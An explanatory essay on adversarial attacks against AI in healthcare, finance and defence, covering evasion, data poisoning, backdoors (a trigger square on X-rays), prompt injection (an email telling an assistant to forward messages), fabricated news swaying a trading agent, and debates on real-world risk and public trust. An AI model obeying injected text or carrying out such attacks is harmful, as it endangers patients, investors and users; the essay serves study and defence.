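# Adversarial manipulation of AI in healthcare, finance and defence, and whether public confidence depends on security

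## What adversarial manipulation is and where these sectors use AI

Adversarial manipulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately changing an AI system's inputs or training data so that it gives a wrong or harmful output. The target is usually a model that learned its task from examples, and the attacker exploits how such models learn. The attacker rarely needs to break into a computer. A sticker on an object or a made-up news story can be enough if the system processes it.

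Researchers have studied such attacks for more than twenty years, at first mainly in spam filters. The attacks now matter to more people because hospitals, financial firms and armed forces use AI for tasks where a wrong output can injure people or cost them money. Specialists disagree about how large the danger is outside the laboratory, and about whether public confidence in AI depends on removing it.

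### Where the three sectors use AI

In hospitals, AI software reads scans, suggests drug doses and answers patients' questions. Stroke software, for example, searches a CT scan of the head for a blocked artery and alerts the specialist team, often before a radiologist has opened the images.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, reports that financial firms use AI for credit scoring, fraud and money-laundering checks, trading and risk management. Models that once advised staff now increasingly make the decision themselves, and their output triggers a further automatic step, such as blocking a payment or approving a loan. A small distortion can therefore affect several automatic steps before anyone checks it. Private investors can use this kind of automation too. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026)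 describes a service that the American broker Robinhood introduced in 2026, which lets customers have outside AI agents trade shares for them. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as placing an order, as well as answer questions. These agents run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to read and write language.

Armed forces want AI for faster and more accurate decisions, and for machines that can operate with little human control. Current examples of such machines include self-steering ground vehicles and aircraft. The *SABER* programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is assembling a red team (a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) to test these machines shortly before they enter service.

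### The main kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most widely used vocabulary for the subject. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images.

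An *evasion attack* alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model produces a wrong output. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. For example, researchers have made a sign-recognition model misclassify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. A printed or painted pattern designed to make an image-recognition model fail is called an *adversarial patch*.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker plants false or altered examples in the data a model learns from. In 2018, researchers showed that small, targeted changes to the training data could misdirect a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, according to *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (Hershkovitz, 2026). The memorandum also contrasts poisoning with older threats. A hacker usually needs access to a protected system and a propagandist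 needs an audience, but a poisoner may need only to leave corrupted material where the developers of future systems are likely to collect it. The people it eventually harms may never see that material.

Some poisoning attacks degrade a model's performance on everything, which routine accuracy checks will usually reveal. Others change the model's answers only for a few chosen cases. The attacker does not always need to falsify the labels. In what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls only the examples, and somebody else labels them in good faith.

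A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose someone adds a small white square to some chest X-rays in a training set and labels those X-rays healthy. The trained model may read ordinary X-rays well but still call any diseased chest healthy when the square is present. Hershkovitz notes that because the behaviour can stay dormant until a crisis, a model's owner may be unable to tell whether it has a backdoor.

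Language models have a particular weakness because they receive instructions and data together as one run of text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions. The user can type such text directly. In the indirect form, a third party hides it in something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. For example, an email might contain a line telling an AI assistant to forward its owner's messages to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to a decades-old one in databases, in which a program mistakes text typed into a form for a command. In a related attack, a *jailbreak*, users try to get past the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's answers.

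In *information injection*, the attacker supplies false evidence rather than false instructions, such as a fabricated report that a chief executive has been arrested. The system acts on it while following its own instructions correctly. The term comes from Wang and Saxena, and the NIST taxonomy has no separate entry for it. Their experiments on a simulated trading agent suggest that it should. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision in 62% of attempts, compared with 14% for prompt injection. An agent with a firm trading goal has reason to disregard a command to forget its instructions, but it is designed to react to news. Wording alone cannot distinguish a false report from a true one of the same form. *Provenance*, a checkable record of where data came from and who changed it, can help.

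Several related problems fall outside the definition. A model that misreads a blurred scan has made an unintentional error. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy, and they leave attacks on the computers that run a model to conventional cybersecurity. Their taxonomy does cover data theft, in which a thief might query a model to learn whether a particular patient's record was in its training data, or to reconstruct the model itself. Theft differs from manipulation because the model may go on giving correct answers to everyone, but an attacker who has copied a model can study the copy for weaknesses and use them to manipulate the original. Using a faked video to deceive a bank clerk is also outside the definition because it manipulates a person, although using the same video to deceive an automated identity check is an evasion attack.

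### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Every system resists some attackers and not others, so a security claim needs a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

Wang and Saxena describe their assumed attacker in unusual detail. The attacker wants to change the trade that a trading agent makes, but knows nothing about the agent's instructions or underlying model, cannot touch its code or training data, lacks the money to move the market and cannot take over a major news agency. The attacker can only post text in public places where the agent gathers news. Success under these conditions is worrying because a stronger attacker could do all of this and more. An attack that required control of the agent's own computer would be much weaker evidence of risk to an ordinary investor.

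Each kind of attack demands control over something different:

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | The input that the model will judge |
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data |
| Backdoor | Training and use | Usually part of the training data, and later an input carrying the trigger |
| Prompt injection | Use | Text that reaches the language model, typed in or hidden in a document |
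| Information injection | Use | A source that the system treats as evidence |

An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as their control over it. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including the numerical values it learned in training. Few real attackers know this much, but defenders run white-box tests to find out the worst case. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. *Grey-box attacks* fall between the two, such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its learned values.

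Keeping a model secret gives limited protection. An attacker can submit an input, note the answer, adjust the input and try again. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to evade an image classifier or similar model. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to develop an attack, and then try that attack on the real target. The success of this method varies widely. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered images of handwritten digits to fool one model, then tested them on others. The other models misclassified between 2% and 87% of the images, depending on the pair of models.

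Studies usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success. Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or the number of shares, whether or not the trade is the one an attacker would have wanted. For a chatbot, success may mean a "harmful" answer, and researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Because these definitions differ, a rate of 60% in one study and 30% in another may not show which system is safer.

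### Why a small change can flip a model

The modern field dates from 2013 and 2014. In 2013, two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently found that they could use a model's own mathematics to search for inputs it would get wrong. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" for images that looked unchanged to a person but that a neural network misclassified.

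A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a much faster method, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and x' is the altered version. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇L, shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step, so every pixel's brightness changes by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Unlike training, which lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal numbers, the attack raises it by changing only the input.

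The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Take an image of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the model answer "tumour" when the total score is above zero and "no tumour" when it is below. A healthy scan scores −1. The weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker now raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Each change shifts the score by only 0.0002 on average, but all of the shifts point the same way:

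10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

The score goes from −1 to +1, and the model reports a tumour.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the shifts cancel. With every weight at exactly 0.01 in size, the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. The attack's effect also depends on the number of pixels. In general, it moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average weight size and n is the number of inputs, so the same attack on 100 pixels instead of 10,000 would shift the score by only 0.02.

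Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly around any input, and that this explains their weakness. To demonstrate this, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, with a step of 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store.

The method works, but the explanation remains in dispute. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted the explanation's central assumption, because the networks behaved less linearly between an ordinary image and its attacked version than they did in random directions. Another proposed explanation is that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people do not perceive. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*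 (2026) addresses it for the type of network most common in image recognition. The worked example therefore shows that small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why any particular medical or military model fails.

As general-purpose language models spread, many researchers in the field began studying them, and attackers' aims widened from causing wrong labels to causing harmful answers or actions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this has made progress harder to achieve and measure, because attackers can now write anything and "harmful" has no formal definition. They add that even the older problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved.

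### Why average accuracy says little about attacks

Developers normally test a model on examples it did not see in training and report the share it gets right. This share is a sound estimate of how the model will do on similar examples that arrive by chance, but not on examples that an attacker chooses.

Ordinary error is the share of test inputs that a model gets wrong. Adversarial error is the share for which at least one permitted alteration, such as changing each pixel by no more than ε, makes the model wrong. The two need separate measurements because a classifier can have a very low ordinary error and a very high adversarial error. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misread 1.6% of ordinary images but 99% after the gradient-sign attack. In that test ε was a quarter of the full brightness range, so the changes were visible, though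 people can still read such digits easily.

Testing with random disturbance does not fill the gap either. Szegedy and colleagues covered digits with so much random noise that they were hardly readable, and a model still classified 51% of them correctly. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although those had been changed far less. The paper describes the failures as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Training on noise also helped little. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to a network's training images, its error rate on attacked digits was 86.2%, against 89.4% for a comparable network trained without the noise. *Robustness* means how well a system keeps working when its inputs are disturbed, by accident or on purpose. These results show that a system can be fairly robust to accidental disturbance but have almost no robustness to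 deliberate attack.

The risk grows when an attacker can try repeatedly. A fraud filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 variants of a fraudulent payment would score 99.9% in a test report. Yet a criminal who blindly submits 1,000 variants would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the outcomes are independent, and one who learns from each refusal should do better. Once a variant works, the criminal can reuse it until somebody notices. The 99.9% is accurate for a variant chosen at random, but it doesn't measure how well the filter withstands someone who keeps trying.

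### Public confidence and trustworthiness

*Public confidence* is people's belief that a system can be relied on, measured by what they say or do. *Trustworthiness* is whether the system deserves to be relied on, whatever people believe. A survey can measure public confidence, but assessing trustworthiness requires evidence about the system itself.

Public confidence in an AI system may not match its security. Patients may refuse a well-tested diagnostic tool because they dislike the idea of a machine reading their scans. Doctors may rely more each month on a dosing model that contains a backdoor, because it has been right every time so far and they would have no reason to doubt it until the trigger appeared. Confidence can also be measured by what people say or by what they do, and the two measures may disagree. For example, a customer who tells an interviewer that AI is unsafe may still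 leave a trading agent switched on.

Security is only part of trustworthiness, because a system could withstand every known attack and still be wrong too often to deserve much trust. Vassilev and colleagues also list accuracy, explainability, privacy and fairness, and point out that developers often cannot fully achieve all of these at once. A model tuned for accuracy alone tends to be less robust against attack, and tuning it for robustness may reduce its accuracy.

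More confidence is therefore not always better. Hershkovitz says the practical aim for public-sector and defence systems is to know how much confidence a piece of data "deserves" and what to do when that confidence breaks down, rather than to trust the data completely. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit users' trust in generative AI. A false answer does the most damage when its reader is not inclined to check it.

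## The main views and where they disagree

How dangerous adversarial manipulation is and what makes people willing to rely on AI are separate questions. Someone can think the threat is serious and still doubt that it has much to do with public confidence.

### The case for testing first

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi and colleagues (2026) criticise regulators for rarely requiring tests of whether clinical AI systems withstand attack. US guidance on medical AI software concentrates on whether performance drifts after release rather than on whether the software can resist deliberate attack. They propose that regulators require adversarial testing, including tests for data poisoning, as part of the application for market approval, and that monitoring for poisoning continue afterwards.

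They argue that attacking these systems is easier than defending them. On their reading of earlier laboratory studies, an attacker may need to corrupt only a few hundred training examples, while a hospital network has to guard every point where data enter. Radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators already have the access an attacker would need. The harm would also be hard to recognise. If a model began missing cancers in one group of patients, doctors might blame the familiar problem of unrepresentative data and spend months on the wrong explanation. The lack of known incidents is therefore weak reassurance, since a successful attack might never be discovered. The attack scenarios are hypothetical, however. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Farhad Abtahi said that the work does not suggest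 anyone is attacking hospitals in this way now, and that the goal is to strengthen safeguards before somebody does.

Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army lieutenant colonel who manages the SABER programme, makes a similar case for defence. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says there is no well-developed way to check AI-enabled battlefield systems that are already deployed for weaknesses under operational conditions. Researchers know many separate ways to attack such systems, but they have not fully explored how an enemy might combine them to cause real harm. DARPA also concedes that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, so the results may not carry over to military operations. Bastian treats that uncertainty as a reason to test, and SABER is to run a series of realistic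 attack exercises over 24 months.

Abtahi and Bastian both want a serious attempt to break each system, with the results given to whoever must decide whether to rely on it. Neither asks for strict proof of security. Abtahi says that no single defence solves the poisoning problem, and a red team can report only on the attacks it tried.

### The case that laboratory attacks overstate the danger

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) is an early and detailed criticism from inside the field. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to invent the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote it. The team looked at research on defences against small changes to an input and found more than fifty papers that used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may alter it only slightly, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. The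 team searched for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and could not find a compelling one.

Real attackers have a goal and usually several ways to reach it. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past copyright-detection software, but can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because viewers want to see the match and will tolerate a worse picture. A spammer writes the message from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

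Gilmer and colleagues then examined other researchers' examples of why small changes matter. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to fail to detect a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern of stickers. Knocking the sign over is easier, works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning, and the cars' designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. Another example was a cheque altered so that a bank's software would read a larger amount. But the machine keeps an image of the cheque, and a teller who compares the image with the payment will reverse it, so a criminal may prefer traditional forgery.

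In their simplest attack, which they call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. This can work against any model that makes mistakes, and many defences against small alterations cause more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Suppose a fraud filter lets through 2% of fraudulent payments, and hardening it against small alterations raises that to 4%. A criminal who alters nothing would then need 25 attempts on average instead of 50.

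None of this shows that AI systems are safe. An attacker who ignores the artificial rules has more options, and Gilmer and colleagues showed how effective these can be. They tested the best-defended digit classifier of the time by drawing a line at a random angle across each image. It took a median of six tries to find an error, and the attack required no knowledge of the model's internals. They argued that researchers were measuring the wrong danger, but they limited this criticism by setting aside data poisoning and accepting that spammers and malware writers are real and motivated.

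Goodfellow dissented on one point in the paper. He argued that, for security, the number of errors a model makes usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The gradient method finds errors of this kind.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined what attackers have actually done. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A cybersecurity company also gave them data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found evasion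 techniques that had been around for decades.

Their explanation is that attackers pick the working method that takes the least money and effort, and defenders deal with the most likely threats first. The model is also only one of the defences an attacker has to beat. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The outer layers block anyone who sends large numbers of trial messages, and the system delays its response, so a spammer gets little feedback to learn from. Researchers also tend to overlook the attacker's labour. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine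 learning from four leading security conferences and found that three gave a cost in money and none measured human effort.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this argument for software that watches computer networks for intruders, on the grounds that outsiders cannot see inside such software or query it freely.

The evidence has two gaps. Incident databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing samples were pages the detector was unsure about, so they would not have included a page that fooled it completely. Apruzzese and colleagues say in their conference slides that they cannot yet prove that real attackers compute gradients. Attackers' preference for easy methods can also be a reason to expect attacks, when the easiest method is to write a few sentences of plain English. For example, Wang and Saxena's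 attacker changes a trading agent's decisions by posting made-up news, which takes no mathematics.

In defence, the sceptical case comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, partly from field trials with printed patches, that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI are less of a risk than academic research implies. The enemy would need to know a good deal about the model and get the right pattern in front of the right sensor, and cheaper kinds of concealment often work better. Combining sensors also helps the defender, since a printed patch that confuses a camera doesn't affect radar.

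Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks that alter the data inside a military network, partly because an enemy with that access could do more destructive things. That reasoning is open to question, because a subtle change to the data may go unnoticed, unlike a destructive attack. They did not study decoys either, and they warn that the risk could grow.

### When a more robust model is worth its cost

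Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) made the sceptical case quantitatively in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, asking how much accuracy a firm should be willing to give up in exchange for robustness. Training a model to resist attack can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model loses. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model makes mistakes at the same rate on attacks as on everything else, and that all mistakes cost the same. Leaving training costs aside, the two models then break even when

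z = p × A

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on inputs that aren't attacks, and attacks make up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. In 10,000 decisions, the ordinary model gets all 100 attacks wrong and 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 595 errors. A model that is 94.05% accurate on everything makes the same number.

On these assumptions, robustness seldom justifies losing much accuracy. The result changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues accept it may in lending. An honest borrower who was wrongly approved may still repay some of the loan, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model remains worthwhile until its accuracy falls to about 86%, according to the same formula adjusted for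 unequal costs.

The calculation also requires a value for p, and nobody has a good estimate of it for attacks that are hard to detect. If Abtahi is right that poisoning could go unnoticed for months, a firm that relies on its own incident records will underestimate p.

Raff and colleagues recommend that most firms look first at the system around the model. For example, cryptographic signatures on training data can show whether someone tampered with it after collection. Signatures are less useful against the insiders Abtahi worries about, because they can confirm who supplied a record but not whether that person was honest.

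### The case that confidence requires security

The belief that people will not rely on AI until it is secure can be set out as a chain:

1. Security makes a system reliable under attack.
2. Reliability earns people's confidence.
3. Confidence allows people to use the system.

The case that confidence depends on security is most persuasive for the armed forces, where an enemy chooses when to attack and a good peacetime record may count for little. DARPA expects that soldiers will be able to trust AI to complete their mission if its SABER programme succeeds, but the wider public may respond differently. For civilian government, the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) calls trustworthiness a precondition for using AI effectively and responsibly. The OECD identified public resistance as a possible obstacle in almost half of the government AI projects it reviewed,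 and links some of that resistance to earlier, well-publicised failures of automated decision-making. A successful attack on one hospital or bank might similarly create resistance to AI at others, even those with secure systems.

The argument that security leads to reliability, reliability to confidence, and confidence to use shows only that security would help. Security is a precondition for use only if people won't use AI without confidence in it, they won't have that confidence unless it is reliable, and it can't be reliable under attack without security. The last condition is close to true by definition if "security" covers the whole system. It may not hold for the model alone, because Facebook's layered spam defence suggests that a fairly reliable system can contain a weak model.

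The link between reliability and confidence is less certain, because people respond to what they can see. A model with a backdoor looks reliable until someone uses the trigger, and a bank could make its fraud filter much harder to evade without customers noticing.

AI systems are also often used without people's confidence. Patients do not normally choose the software that reads their scans, bank customers do not choose the fraud filter, and soldiers use the equipment they are given. An unpopular system may therefore stay in service for years, although doctors and soldiers who doubt it can ignore its advice.

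The chain is more defensible as a claim about what people ought to do. A hospital has good reason not to offer an insecure dosing system, whether or not the public would accept it.

### The case that confidence rests on performance and institutions

One view is that confidence depends on what patients can judge, which is whether a service works for them, whether somebody answers for mistakes, and whether the organisation in charge has treated them well before. On this view, technical security matters mainly to specialists, because few patients could judge a report on a model's resistance to poisoning.

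The OECD's survey of its member countries gives this some support. People who trust public institutions tend to be more hopeful about government use of AI, as do people who think that public bodies handle data well and that governments regulate new technology appropriately. This pattern holds among individuals, but the public in a high-trust country is not necessarily more positive about AI. The OECD recommends clear accountability, ways for people to seek redress, and continuous monitoring. It also considers better public services one of the most direct ways to increase trust.

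These associations do not show that trust in an institution causes confidence in its AI, since some people may simply be more optimistic about everything. The survey also provides little evidence about manipulation. It covered six expectations: tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal information, human oversight, transparency and fair treatment. Protecting personal information is a security matter, but it concerns theft and misuse of data. The survey did not cover whether an outsider could trick the system into a wrong decision, so the answers cannot show that people would be indifferent to that.

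### O'Neill's case for trustworthiness

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that increasing trust is the wrong aim. She writes about people and institutions, but much of her argument also applies to AI.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) doubted that opinion polls reveal whom people trust. Many people who tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations and complain about delays. People's actions are better evidence, but only when they have a choice. Someone with no alternative to tap water shows neither trust nor distrust by drinking it. The same is true of a patient whose hospital uses AI without offering an alternative.

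In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called having more trust "a stupid aim". The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. A sensible person tries to trust the trustworthy and no one else, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. One might trust a teacher to teach a child to read but not to drive the school minibus.

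On this view, a campaign to raise confidence in an insecure AI system would do harm, because more people would be exposed to an attack and fewer of them would check the output. Only the firms and hospitals behind the system can be judged for honesty, since a model has no intentions to be honest about. Competence and reliability can be judged in the system as well as in those organisations.

In *The quest for trustworthiness*, O'Neill (2009) asks how patients who lack expertise can assess those who have it. She suggests that institutions should supply simple, usable evidence, and that the best evidence often comes from making themselves vulnerable. For example, she trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. An AI supplier could offer similar evidence by accepting liability for losses from manipulation, which a patient could understand without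 reading a security report.

O'Neill does not think proof can replace trust. In her lectures she says people need trust "precisely because all guarantees are incomplete". She is also wary of formal accountability, because professionals start working to meet targets and neglect the job. A midwife told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby.

Compulsory security tests could fail in the same way if suppliers designed their systems to pass them. Something similar has already happened in research, where the papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised were judged largely on a single measure of robustness. Later work showed that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Anyone who wants evidence of trustworthiness, as O'Neill does, therefore has to ask what a test gives suppliers an incentive to do.

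### Which views are compatible

The two views of the threat conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different attacks. Gilmer's view that invisible changes to images are an unlikely weapon and Abtahi's that a hospital insider could poison training data can both be right. Both sides also question how well laboratory research applies in the field. DARPA wants tests under battlefield conditions because the existing results may not apply there, and Zhang and colleagues, despite their scepticism, recommend that the US Defense Department reproduce published attacks to see which matter in operations.

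The main disagreement is over what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Abtahi would require developers to show that a system has withstood attack before it reaches patients. Raff would have a firm show that an attack is likely and costly before paying for a more robust model. The best policy may differ by sector, because payments can often be reversed, unlike drug overdoses or missile strikes.

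The claim that public confidence depends on security could be about what people do or what they should do. If the public will in fact refuse insecure AI, then an institution's reputation cannot be enough to win public confidence, and the two views conflict. If the claim is only that people should refuse insecure AI, both views can be true. That would be worrying, since people might then rely on a vulnerable system because they trust the hospital that runs it. O'Neill's argument is compatible with either account of how people behave, but it conflicts with any plan to improve security, or an institution's image, merely to make the public feel more confident.

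### Four disputed questions

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts:

- **Do attacks work under real conditions?** A useful test gives the attacker only the access that a real one could get and leaves the surrounding checks switched on. An attack that fails against a camera on a moving drone may still work on a scan that reaches the software as a digital file.

- **Do people notice?** Much of the sceptical case relies on the bank teller, the radiologist or the analyst who reviews the output. If they tend to accept what the system tells them, or see only a small share of its decisions, human review protects less than it appears to.

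- **Do defences and tests give real assurance?** A defence may stop the attacks its designers had in mind and fail against the next one. Those who want compulsory testing need to show that a pass predicts how a system will fare against attackers who know about the test and adapt to it.

- **Does confidence respond to security?** Answering this means varying a system's security, or what people learn about it, while holding accuracy and the institution constant, and then watching what people do as well as what they say. A survey showing that people worry about AI would not be enough, since they may be worried about their privacy or their jobs.

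## Attacks on medical images and training data

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) made an early case that attackers would target health care. It combined laboratory evidence that tiny changes to an image can reverse a model's diagnosis with an account of who in American medicine would profit from making such changes.

### The first experiments

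The laboratory result came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). Finlayson, Chung and colleagues trained three image classifiers similar to the best-known medical systems of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of moles.

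The team attacked each model in two ways. The first applied the fast gradient sign method in 20 small steps, making changes that people could not see. The second added an adversarial patch, which is plainly visible but works on any image. As a control, the team also pasted in patches made from real medical images that the model strongly associated with the wrong answer. The table shows the share of images each model classified correctly.

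| Images given to the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, made on a substitute model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, made on a substitute model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

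The control matters because it shows that the adversarial patches did much more than cover up part of the picture.

Finlayson and colleagues call the substitute-model attacks black-box, but the substitute had the same architecture as its target, so "grey-box" is more accurate. They had a reason to assume an attacker would know the architecture, since nearly all successful medical image models of the time were adapted from a few public networks. Still, the results don't show how well an attacker would do without that knowledge.

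Later attacks need less knowledge of the model. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) describes one against models that interpret images and text together. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals, but must be able to send it queries and see the scores it gives to possible next words, which the finished text does not show.

### Who would want to alter a scan

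Finlayson's group considered insurance fraud more fully than any other motive. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and insurers use software to check their claims. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud at $250 billion. One common practice is "upcoding", billing for a more expensive service than the one provided. In their 2018 paper, they also mention a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

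They imagined an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier confirms the need. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. The insurer could check that the picture belongs to the right patient, which is feasible because skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The dermatologist could then alter the patient's real photograph so that the classifier reports melanoma. If the dermatologist chose borderline moles, on which specialists disagree, a human reviewer would struggle to show that the classifier was wrong.

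This example partly answers Gilmer and colleagues, who found no compelling case of an attacker who needed undetectable changes, because the insurer keeps the image and may ask an expert to look at it. But the example was a forecast about how insurers would use AI, and existing fraud did not require an attack on an image model. Simpler tricks might work even if insurers did use AI that way. Rotating an image to a particular angle can fool some classifiers, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle.

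Other parties could have motives too. An insurer that had to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed disease could alter images of mild cases so that fewer patients qualified. A drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment to make a trial succeed.

All of these attackers want money, and that affects which image they would change. A fraudulent dermatologist needs to alter only the copy sent to the insurer, and gains nothing by making a hospital's software miss a cancer. The unnecessary operation injures the patient. An attacker who wants hospital software to miss disease has a different motive and would need access to the hospital's systems.

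### How a scan reaches the model

Arrangements differ between hospitals, but a scan typically takes this route:

1. The scanner turns its measurements into an image and attaches the patient's details.
2. It sends the file over the hospital network to a central archive, called a picture archiving and communication system (PACS).
3. The archive, or a program connected to it, forwards a copy to the AI software, which may run in the hospital or on the supplier's computers.
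4. The software resizes the image, adjusts its brightness values and gives it to the model.
5. The result goes to the radiologist, who can also open the original scan.
6. Months or years later, the hospital or supplier may use stored scans and their diagnoses to train a new version.

An attacker can interfere before an image is taken, without touching a computer. Finlayson's group suggested that an ophthalmologist could stick an adversarial patch on the lens of a retinal camera so that a model would classify every eye as diseased.

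To alter a scan between steps 1 and 4, an attacker needs some way to change the file before the model reads it, such as an account with editing rights on the archive or control of a computer that handles the file on its way. The strongest invisible attacks also require a copy of the model or a good substitute, and the changes must survive the resizing in step 4. But hospitals take scans in standard positions and at standard exposures, so the attacker does not have to deal with the changes in lighting and viewing angle that make road signs and vehicles harder to attack.

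In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) looked for practical ways to attack AI medical devices. They chose 20 of the 521 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by late 2022, identified or estimated which algorithm each one used, and searched for published attacks on that type of algorithm. They concluded that attacks at the time of use are easier than poisoning because fewer inputs have to be altered. To poison a hospital's training data through its equipment, an outsider would have to control shared devices for long enough to corrupt many patients' records. The survey identifies possible risks, because an attack on a type of algorithm may not work on a particular product that uses it.

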